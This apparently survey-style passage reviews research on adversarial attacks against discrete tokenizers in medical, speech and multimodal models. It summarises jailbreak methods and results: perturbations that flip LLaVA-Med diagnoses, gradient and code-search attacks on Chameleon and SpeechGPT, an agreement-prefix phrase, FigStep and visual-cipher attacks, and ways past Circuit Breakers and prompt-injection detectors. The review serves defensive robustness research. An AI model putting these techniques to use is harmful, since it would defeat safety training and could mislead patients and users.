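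Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues tested this difference directly in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (November 2026) by attacking four tokenizers. LlamaGen VQ-16 has one learned codebook. UniTok has eight, as does MedITok, which has the same architecture but was trained on clinical images. The fourth uses finite scalar quantization (FSQ), which rounds each coordinate of an embedding to fixed levels and has no learned codebook.

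The images were chest X-rays, retinal photographs and photographs of skin lesions, with 256 from each dataset. Loughzali and colleagues tested two classifiers on every image. One took the image that the tokenizer's decoder reconstructed from the codes, and the other was a linear classifier that took the quantized tokens directly. The performance measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the classifier ranks every pair incorrectly.

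Their main label-free attack pushes each embedding towards the nearest quantization boundary and then keeps pushing. As a control, they used a version that stops rewarding further movement once the code has changed. They also ran a supervised attack, which uses the correct diagnosis and follows the gradient through the encoder, quantizer, decoder and image classifier. The table gives the average AUC at 2/255, first for the reconstructed image and then for the tokens:

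| Tokenizer | No attack | Supervised attack | Control | Label-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 0.945 / 0.863 | 0.005 / 0.762 | 0.940 / 0.864 | 0.901 / 0.836 |
| UniTok | 0.946 / 0.907 | 0.000 / 0.764 | 0.939 / 0.886 | 0.921 / 0.721 |
| MedITok | 0.954 / 0.919 | 0.000 / 0.744 | 0.951 / 0.868 | 0.923 / 0.239 |
| FSQ | 0.847 / 0.855 | 0.000 / 0.780 | 0.842 / 0.764 | 0.850 / 0.769 |

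(The paper's main text measures budgets on pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, which would make 2/255 equal to 1/255 on the usual scale. Its appendix gives the same results under the usual pixel convention, so the exact budget is unclear.)

On MedITok, the control and the label-free attack both changed nearly all of the codes (99.3% and 98.6%), but the token classifier's AUC was 0.868 under the control and 0.239 under the attack. They differed in how far they moved the embeddings, which was 22 units for the control and 50 for the attack.

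The supervised attack on FSQ changed only 43.7% of the codes, less than half the share that the control changed on any tokenizer, but it still reduced the AUC on reconstructed images to zero.

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that movement beyond the boundary causes the harm. That fits the results for MedITok well and those for UniTok partly, but distance can't be the whole explanation, because the label-free attack on LlamaGen VQ-16 also moved the embeddings twice as far as the control, yet the token classifier's AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.836. The direction of the movement and the features the classifier has learned to use must matter too.

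Tests with random noise also show that the number of changed codes is only loosely related to the damage. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) added noise to embeddings and then decoded the resulting codes. A LlamaGen tokenizer with 16,384 codes tolerated changes to about 27% of its tokens before the picture degraded, while a tokenizer with 1,024 codes began to degrade at about 10%. Loughzali and colleagues' control changed about 97% of a LlamaGen tokenizer's codes with little effect on the reconstruction. On X-rays, a standard measure of visible difference from the original rose only from 0.103 to 0.112. The share of codes an attacker has to change therefore seems to vary, even between closely related tokenizers.

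### Answers from a medical chatbot

The label-free attack also worked on LLaVA-Med, a medical language model that uses MedITok as its image encoder. Loughzali and colleagues computed the perturbations from MedITok alone, without using the question, the correct answer or any gradient from the language model. They then asked what kind of image it was and which part of the body it showed. The following results are for 99 pairs of images and questions that the model had answered correctly before the attack:

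| Budget | Codes changed by the attack | Correct under the attack | Correct under the control | Correct under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98.7% | 59% | 96% | 99% |
| 4/255 | 99.8% | 13% | 97% | 99% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 1% | 98% | 98% |

At the smallest budget, the attack changed nearly all the codes, but most answers were still right. As the budget grew, the embeddings moved farther and more answers were wrong. Random noise at 8/255 changed about 75% of the codes but did almost no harm.

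The attack also changed diagnoses. At 8/255, LLaVA-Med reported diabetic retinopathy in all seven healthy retinas that it had judged correctly before the attack, and called all six malignant skin lesions benign. It missed the disease in only three of ten affected retinas. These counts are small, and the attacker didn't choose which way the diagnosis would change. But the results show that an attacker can corrupt a language model's answers through its tokenizer without access to the language model.

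### The attack missing from the medical study

Loughzali and colleagues' main finding, which they call path-dependence, is that an attack's effect depends on whether the diagnosis is made from the reconstructed image or from the tokens. The supervised attack severely degrades diagnosis from the reconstructed image but has little effect on diagnosis from the tokens, and the label-free attack does the reverse, most clearly on MedITok. They conclude that no single number can describe a tokenizer's robustness.

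But the supervised attack and the BPDA tests of defenses both took their loss from the classifier that reads reconstructed images, not from the token classifier. The label-free attacks used no classifier. The AUC of 0.74 to 0.78 on tokens therefore measures only how well an attack on one classifier transfers to another, and is not evidence that the token classifier is robust.

An attacker could easily run a direct attack by computing the token classifier's loss and copying the gradient past the quantizer. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this with UniTok, whose codes went to a classifier without a decoder in between, and accuracy fell to zero at 2/255. They used ordinary photographs and a different classifier, so the medical result could differ, but there is no good reason to expect the medical token classifier to survive.

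Other results from Bhagwatkar and colleagues support a narrower version of path-dependence, in which an attack can damage one use of the codes and leave another intact. When they made UniTok's classifier output a chosen wrong label, the picture reconstructed from the same codes still looked like the original, and the model classified the reconstruction correctly. When they instead moved the embeddings towards those of another picture, the reconstruction changed as well. A use that survives one attack might still fail under an attack designed for it.

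### Defenses for medical tokenizers

Loughzali and colleagues tested six defenses. The first adds random noise to the pixels. The second, stochastic quantization smoothing, adds noise to the embeddings, quantizes them repeatedly and takes a majority vote. The third fine-tunes the encoder to keep its codes stable, and the fourth fine-tunes the decoder to produce realistic images even from attacked codes. The last two combine encoder fine-tuning with another defense, smoothing in one case and decoder fine-tuning in the other.

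The next table shows the AUC under the label-free attack at 8/255, again for reconstructed images and then for tokens. It covers the two tokenizers whose token classifiers suffered most:

| Defense | MedITok | UniTok |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.697 / 0.104 | 0.856 / 0.409 |
| Noise on the pixels | 0.889 / 0.828 | 0.902 / 0.835 |
| Smoothing at the quantizer | 0.719 / 0.105 | 0.843 / 0.410 |
| Encoder fine-tuning | 0.720 / 0.125 | 0.847 / 0.653 |
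| Decoder fine-tuning | 0.869 / 0.104 | 0.890 / 0.409 |
| Encoder and decoder fine-tuning | 0.870 / 0.125 | 0.900 / 0.653 |

Adding smoothing to encoder fine-tuning changed the AUC on tokens by less than 0.013. Decoder fine-tuning couldn't help the token classifier because the classifier doesn't use the decoder.

Pixel noise looks best here, but it barely helped LlamaGen VQ-16 or FSQ. The paper also reports no BPDA result for it, and an attacker who knew about the noise could average gradients over many random samples of it.

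The fine-tuned defenses failed an adaptive test. Their AUC on reconstructed images was between 0.858 and 0.996 in static tests, but under BPDA it fell to about zero for all three tokenizers with learned codebooks. Loughzali and colleagues attribute the earlier scores to gradient masking. A simpler explanation for encoder fine-tuning is that the defense may never have covered this attack. Fine-tuning trained the encoder against attacks that push embeddings over boundaries, and it still resisted attacks of that type, with an average AUC of 0.800 to 0.915. BPDA used a different loss, based on the diagnosis from the reconstructed image.

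The method that failed here differs a lot from the one Bhagwatkar and colleagues used to fine-tune encoders successfully, so the two results may not conflict. Loughzali and colleagues trained on 128 images per dataset, using adversarial examples generated in advance. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet and computed new perturbations against the current encoder at every step. Examples generated in advance soon become outdated, because the encoder can learn to resist them while remaining vulnerable to other perturbations. The medical result is therefore a reason to be wary of small-scale fine-tuning and static tests, but not strong evidence against adversarial fine-tuning of tokenizers.

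### Scalar quantization

FSQ was a partial exception. After fine-tuning, its AUC under BPDA ranged from 0.014 to 0.781 on the retina and skin images. Under another adaptive attack, the encoder-tuned version kept an average AUC of 0.234 to 0.264, compared with about zero for the learned codebooks. Those averages are well below 0.5, so the classifier ranked most pairs of images incorrectly.

Scalar quantization doesn't protect a model by itself, since the supervised attack reduced undefended FSQ to an AUC of zero. The better results after fine-tuning could reflect some real robustness, or the 50-step attack may have been too weak.

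Research on speech recognition shows how a standard BPDA attack can give misleading results. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026, *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*) passed attacked recordings through codecs that use a series of codebooks. The first codebook approximates the signal, and each later one encodes what the earlier ones missed. Against an attack that ignored the codec, this reduced the word error rate of Whisper, a speech recognition model, from 38.5% to between 8.9% and 11.1%.

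Defenses with an intermediate number of codebooks seemed to work best. Prescott and colleagues then compared two adaptive attacks. One used BPDA with the identity function as the substitute gradient, averaged over noisy copies of the recording. The other replaced each lookup with a weighted average of the codes, much as Chen and colleagues had done for pixels.

The weighted-average attack first spreads weight over several codes, then concentrates it on the nearest ones so that the average approaches the real lookup. The final test always uses the real quantizer. This attack largely removed the advantage of using an intermediate number of codebooks, while BPDA did not. Prescott and colleagues conclude that the identity version of BPDA can overestimate robustness because it ignores where the codes are.

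This is a reason to try both substitutes on a learned codebook. It applies less directly to FSQ, because the identity function may approximate the rounding of single coordinates fairly well. FSQ's remaining AUC is too uneven and too lightly tested to support a claim that scalar quantization is safer.

### Smoothing at the quantizer

Of the six medical defenses, only stochastic quantization smoothing has a formal guarantee, derived from randomized smoothing. The supervised attack at 8/255 still reduced its AUC to zero on all four tokenizers. The guarantee covers only small changes to the embeddings, and the attack can make larger ones.

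The paper's settings limit how large the guarantee can be. Loughzali and colleagues used 100 random draws per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 100 draws agree, the method can only conclude that the most common answer has a probability of at least

$$0.001^{1/100} \approx 0.933.$$

By Cohen and colleagues' formula, this gives a radius of about $1.5\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The largest noise in the study was 0.1, so the radius is at most about 0.15. At the smallest budget tested, 0.5/255, the label-free attack moved FSQ's embeddings by 0.31 to 0.53 and MedITok's by 13 to 20. These movements all exceed the radius if the paper measures noise and movement on the same scale. Larger noise would extend the guarantee but also change more codes in unattacked images.

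A classifier can also have a high certification rate and still be useless. With FSQ, the method certified at least 98% of the X-rays and retina photographs, but accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than chance on these balanced sets. Certification only guarantees that a small change to an image won't alter the classifier's answer, and a classifier that gives every image the same answer meets that guarantee. Developers should therefore report how many images are both certified and correctly classified.

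### Comparing discrete and continuous encoders

Neither Bhagwatkar et al. nor Loughzali et al. compared a discrete encoder with an otherwise identical continuous one. Their results show that models with quantizers can fail under small perturbations, but not whether the quantizers made those models harder to attack.

Published results for LLaVA-1.5, which uses continuous visual tokens, allow a rough comparison with UniTok-MLLM. The VQAv2 figures for LLaVA come from Schlarmann and colleagues, and the OK-VQA figures from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). Both fine-tuned encoders had a training budget of 4/255. All results are accuracy in percent:

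| Model | VQAv2, no attack | VQAv2, 4/255 | OK-VQA, no attack | OK-VQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original CLIP | 74.5 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 11.7 |
| UniTok-MLLM, original tokenizer | 73.2 | 8.5 | 59.6 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned CLIP | 68.3 | 30.5 | 52.4 | 30.4 |
| UniTok-MLLM, fine-tuned tokenizer | 67.4 | 44.4 | 53.0 | 29.9 |

The discrete model did better on VQAv2. On OK-VQA, the continuous model did better with the original encoders, and the two were almost equal after fine-tuning. The best continuous encoder in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reached 39.9% on OK-VQA at 4/255, while the best version of UniTok reached 33.9%.

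These differences may have little to do with quantization, because the systems also use different language models, encoders and training data, and the attacks differed too. For the same LLaVA model with the original CLIP, the two papers report captioning scores of 3.1 and 12.9 at 4/255, so the 2026 attack may have been weaker. In all these comparisons, adversarial fine-tuning made a larger difference than the choice between discrete and continuous tokens.

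The closest thing to a matched comparison comes from radio. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, trained networks to recognize six types of radio signal. Two of the classifiers had the same architecture, except that one had a quantizer with 128 codes between its encoder and its final layers. Without an attack, the continuous classifier was 100% accurate and the discrete one 99.5%. Under a multi-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.1, the continuous classifier's accuracy fell to about 33% and the discrete one's to about 90%.

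That is a large advantage for quantization, but the discrete classifier was also trained with extra loss terms that regulate its use of codes. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic made the quantizer random too, so that an embedding usually gets a nearby code but sometimes a more distant one. They describe no attack that averages gradients over these random choices or uses a substitute designed for the codebook. The attack they used may therefore have worked properly on the continuous classifier but not on the discrete one.

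## Jailbreaks of models whose inputs are all discrete

Attackers can steer the codes of UniTok and MedITok, but causing a wrong caption or diagnosis is easier than getting a model to comply with a request it has learned to refuse. Some models receive only discrete inputs, so how well they resist jailbreaks shows how much protection discreteness gives. Chameleon, which turns each picture into 1,024 codes, is closest to the proposed remedy.

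### Chameleon with and without its tokenizer

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues published the first end-to-end gradient attacks on Chameleon in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (October 2024). Their attacker had the model's weights and could change the image without limit. They trained a small network to imitate the tokenizer's lookup and computed gradients through that network instead. One version of the network produced vectors that went straight into the language model. The other produced a weight for every code, so the language model received a blend of codes.

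They made a separate picture for each of 80 harmful requests and measured how many requests drew a harmful reply. For comparison, they also optimized a short string of text for each request. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Attack | Stand-in left in place | Real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, stand-in produces vectors | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Picture, stand-in produces weights over codes | 71.3 | 47.5 |
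| Optimized text | – | 63.8 |
| No attack | – | 2.5 |

Rando and colleagues conclude that jailbreak images outperform text, but this holds only when the stand-in replaces the real tokenizer. With the real tokenizer, optimized text succeeded on 51 of the 80 requests, and the better set of images on 38. An outsider can't replace the tokenizer of a model that runs on a company's servers. Someone who runs their own copy can, but they can also alter the model's internal states to stop it refusing, which worked on up to 81.3% of requests in the same paper.

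Discretization therefore hindered the attacker somewhat. With the stand-in in place, Chameleon in effect takes continuous visual tokens, and many pictures that jailbroke this version failed once the tokenizer converted them to discrete codes. The pictures made with free vectors all failed, presumably because those vectors differed too much from the embeddings of the codes the tokenizer actually assigned.

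A 47.5% success rate is still high, and a better attack might raise it. Rando and colleagues used the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes while optimizing, which Athalye and colleagues had found can badly weaken an attack. The result also depended heavily on one setting. Other values gave success rates from zero to 36% against the real tokenizer, so a team that tuned less could have concluded that Chameleon resists image attacks.

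Rando and colleagues optimized a single picture on ten requests and tried it on 80 new ones. It succeeded 72.5% of the time, the paper's headline figure, compared with 50.0% for a text string optimized the same way. But the 72.5% comes from the version with free vectors, which never succeeded with the real tokenizer in the earlier test. They estimate that a successful picture took less than half as much computation as a successful text string, but that comparison also counts success with the stand-in.

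An attacker without access to the weights would probably do better with text than with pictures. None of the pictures worked on a larger Chameleon model. On a LLaVA model, the pictures raised the rate of harmful replies only from 8.8% to 10.0%, while the text strings raised it to as much as 41.3%.

### A text-trained defense meets image codes

One result from Chameleon favors discrete inputs. Rando and colleagues applied Circuit Breakers, a defense that retrains a model to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers, and then optimized new attacks against the defended model. The images succeeded on 0.0% and 3.8% of requests, depending on the stand-in, and the text strings on 10.0%. The best image in the test with many requests also reached 10.0%. The defense was trained only on text, yet it protected against image attacks at least as well as against text attacks.

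The distribution claim predicts this result, since Chameleon handles image codes exactly as it handles word pieces. But Circuit Breakers works on internal states, so it might also carry over to continuous visual tokens, and the experiment had no continuous model for comparison. The defense also damaged the model. About a third of the replies to the pictures were neither harmful nor refusals, and Rando and colleagues excluded some gibberish that the automatic judge might have counted as harmful.

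Nasr and colleagues later broke Circuit Breakers on every request they tried, using ordinary text that a language model had learned to write through trial and error. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100% success rate against both released Circuit Breakers models, with only three changes to an attack that the defense's inventors had used. Their attack alters the input vectors directly, which an attacker limited to codes can't do. Nasr and colleagues' attack doesn't need that access, so the pictures' low success rates may reflect a weak search.

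Image codes also let developers reuse a common text filter, which rejects prompts that the language model assigns a low probability. GCG, the program that produced the text strings, makes prompts improbable, so the filter may catch them. But the model assigned the jailbreak pictures a higher probability than ordinary pictures, so the filter would have let them through.

### Codes for speech

Some speech models, such as SpeechGPT, turn sound into codes in much the same way. Kang, Xu and Li (2024) found in *AdvWave* that this step hinders gradient-based attacks, and designed an attack to get around it.

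The attack follows the two steps suggested earlier for Q-MLLM. It first finds codes that get the language model to comply, then adjusts a sound until it produces those codes. The attacker makes the sound resemble everyday noise, such as a car horn, and adds it after the spoken request.

An attack designed around the codebook raised SpeechGPT's rate of harmful replies on 520 spoken requests from 5.3% to 60.3%. An attack that ignored the codebook, using text strings optimized on a related language model and then read aloud, reached only 17.0%. SpeechGPT would thus have seemed fairly safe if tested only with the second attack.

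The same framework reached attack success rates of 88.4% on Qwen2-Audio and 75.1% on LLaMA-Omni, which both use continuous speech features. SpeechGPT was the hardest of the three to attack. Kang and colleagues suspect this is because of its extensive training on user conversations, though its discrete codes could also explain it. The models also differed a lot before the attack, with LLaMA-Omni giving harmful replies to 52.3% of the unaltered recordings.

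*Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2025) attacked SpeechGPT without gradients from the language model. The attack program swaps codes one position at a time, keeps the swap that brings the model closest to a harmful reply, and then builds a recording that produces the final sequence. It succeeded 89% of the time on average, compared with 23% for plain spoken requests. A version that used only optimized sound, with no spoken request, succeeded 83% of the time. The test covered just 60 questions and relied mainly on human judgment, so the 89% isn't comparable with Kang and colleagues' 60.3%.

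Both teams show that an attacker can find harmful code sequences and produce real recordings that yield them. However, these attackers could add new sound freely. An attacker who may change each pixel of a photograph by at most 4/255 has much less control over the resulting codes.

Speech models also offer a test of the distribution claim on unaltered inputs. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, gave 12 models the same 246 harmful requests in writing and as speech. If codes help refusals carry over from text, models with codes should do about as well on speech as on writing. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful reply, in percent, for the three models that the paper examines most closely:

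| Model | Speech input | Written requests | Spoken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | Codes | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous | 9.6 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous | 6.9 | 7.3 |

(Another table in the paper gives 26.4% for GLM-4-Voice on spoken requests.)

Peng and colleagues conclude that codes, combined with training on mixed speech and text, are the most promising route to robust models. The contrast between GLM-4-Voice and LLaMA-Omni supports this, but Qwen2-Audio has continuous inputs and did better than either. Across the ten open models they tested, the three with codes averaged 24.8% on spoken requests and the seven with continuous features averaged 25.9%. The continuous models ranged from 7.3% to 58.9%, so training probably matters much more than whether the speech is converted to codes.

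Codes gave even less protection against the strongest attack in the benchmark, a version of AdvWave that needs no access to the model's weights. The attack uses a language model to reword the request until the target complies, then converts the result to speech. It succeeded 96.2% of the time on average across the 12 models. Even if all its failures were on the three open models that use codes, it would have succeeded on them about 85% of the time.

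### Text alone

Text prompts are fully discrete, and safety training covers them better than any other kind of input. Even perfect text-space projection would only make an image about as safe as text. Text jailbreaks therefore show roughly the best robustness that projection could achieve with a given language model.

The text strings used against Chameleon came from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 program that searches for a suffix to add to a harmful request. GCG calculates gradients as if tokens could change gradually, but uses them only to list promising replacements. It then runs the model on many candidates, keeps the one that brings the model closest to complying, and repeats. The gradients don't need to be very accurate, because GCG checks each candidate on the real model. GCG is slow, but it showed that a search can work even when the input can't be changed gradually.

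Attackers often don't need a search. Ding and colleagues tested four multimodal models on harmful written requests with no image, then added the same phrase to each request, telling the model to begin by agreeing. LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate rose from 10.77% to 98.85%. The rates for the larger LLaVA model and InternVL-Chat rose from 1.92% and 11.15% to about 97%. InternLM-XComposer-2.5's rate rose less, from zero to 37.31%.

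The size of the effect depends partly on how successes are counted. Ding and colleagues also used a cruder measure, which counts a reply as safe if it contains any of a list of typical refusal expressions. By that measure, the phrase raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 4.23% to 41.73%. The list includes the word "illegal", which a harmful reply might also contain, so the measure probably misses many successful attacks.

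A user who can type has little reason to perturb an image to attack these models, because a single manually written sentence can jailbreak them. Even a flawless version of ETA's mapping would not have prevented that.

The models in that test date from 2023 and 2024, but stronger defenses for text have also failed against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues relied mostly on methods that don't use gradients from the target model's output back to the prompt. In one, a language model proposes prompts and is trained on their scores to write better ones. In another, a program keeps the most successful prompts and has a language model vary them. Against RPO, a defense that adds an optimized protective text to each prompt, the first method succeeded 98% of the time. A gradient attack on the same defense reached 96%, so gradient search through text can also work well.

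Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and compared them with the automated search on a subset of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. People who write jailbreaks by hand don't use gradients, so making inputs discrete doesn't hinder them.

Despite these results, discretization could still help when the attacker controls only the image, such as a picture on a web page that an AI assistant reads for someone else. This attacker can't add a sentence to the user's prompt, so a defense that stopped perturbations would remove one of their options, although they could still put the sentence in the picture.

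### Requests written or implied in pictures

*FigStep* (2023) introduced an attack in which the attacker types the harmful request into a plain white image and adds a harmless-looking written instruction to fill in the steps. The attack doesn't need gradients or access to the model's internals, and it contains no hidden perturbation for a quantizer to remove.

In Ding and colleagues' tests of FigStep, a discrete, readable description of the picture helped some models much more than others. ECSO, which replaces the picture with a caption when the model flags its own answer as unsafe, cut the rate of unsafe replies from 58.6% to 37.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 61.6% to 15.0% on the 13B version, but only from 47.4% to 41.2% on InternVL-Chat. Part of the shortfall may come from unsafe answers that the models failed to flag. When the attack added the phrase that asks for agreement, ECSO cut the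 rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B only from 62.0% to 59.0%.

Text-space projection might help against FigStep by turning the letters in the picture into the corresponding word pieces. The language model would then receive the harmful request as text and might refuse it. But each visual token covers a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, which may hold only part of a letter, and the nearest-word rule doesn't ensure that a row of patches becomes a readable sentence. If the words were garbled, FigStep would also fail, but only because the model could no longer read text in pictures. Q-MLLM's high score against FigStep doesn't show which would happen with text-space projection, because Q-MLLM's codes are not words. A useful test would report both refusals and reading accuracy.

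Pictures can also imply a harmful request without containing it as text. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested four ways of doing this:

- A cipher spells out the request in symbols, and a second picture lists the word that each symbol stands for.
- An edited scene shows a harmless object, such as a banana, where the setting implies a dangerous one.
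- An edited book cover or sign has a harmless word in place of a harmful one that people would still recognize from the design.
- A set of visual riddles has the harmful words as its answers.

For each attack, they also built a text version that works similarly, such as a cipher made of nonsense words or a passage with "banana" in place of the dangerous object. The two attacks with edited pictures share one text version. Three language models judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful if any of up to five attempts got a clear and useful answer. The table gives success rates in percent, with the text version first and the picture version second. The last column is FigStep, which has no text version here.

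| Model | Cipher | Swapped object | Swapped word | Riddles | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9 | 8.1 / 4.1 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 39.6 / 13.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2 | 16.9 / 11.5 | 16.9 / 14.4 | 24.5 / 13.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5 | 58.8 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 32.8 | 67.9 / 52.2 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5 | 19.0 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 48.6 | – / 6.3 | 10.1 |
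| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2 | 29.5 / 35.6 | 29.5 / 51.5 | 51.6 / 29.6 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4 | 39.0 / 41.1 | 39.0 / 58.1 | 62.3 / 38.4 | 11.3 |

Azulay and colleagues see a gap between how well safety training covers text and how well it covers pictures. The clearest example is the cipher attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, which succeeded nearly four times as often with pictures as with text. But the picture version did better in only 11 of the 23 comparisons. Text riddles always succeeded more often than visual ones, partly because models more often misunderstood the pictures. Some of the low scores for pictures may therefore reflect poor visual reasoning, and they warn that picture attacks could become more effective as models improve.

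The text versions also roughly indicate how well text-space projection could work against these attacks, since they carry a similar hidden request in words. Projection might have protected Claude Haiku 4.5 from the cipher and Gemini 3.1 Pro from the edited pictures, because both models resisted the text versions much better. It would have done little for Gemini 3 Flash, which the text cipher jailbroke 89.3% of the time. This estimate probably assumes more legible text than projection would produce, because the text versions were written in clean sentences and ETA's mapping produced mostly gibberish.

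The edited scenes show the limit most clearly. A perfect projection would turn a picture of a banana into the word "banana", which contains nothing for a safeguard to flag. The harmful meaning arises only when the language model infers what the scene implies, so changing the form of the input can't remove it. In a preliminary analysis of a smaller Qwen model, Azulay and colleagues found signs that this inference happens late in the model's processing, possibly after the point where it would normally start to refuse.

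Checking the model's reply avoids the problem, because a harmful answer is readable text whatever form the request took. Azulay and colleagues found that a small classifier flagged most of the harmful replies to the visual cipher and rarely flagged refusals. ETA also checks replies. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses continuous visual tokens, it lowered the unsafe rate from 58.6% to 7.8% on FigStep and from 98.85% to 2.31% on written requests with the added phrase. Neither team attacked its checker directly. Nasr and colleagues attacked four prompt-injection detectors and evaded three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.
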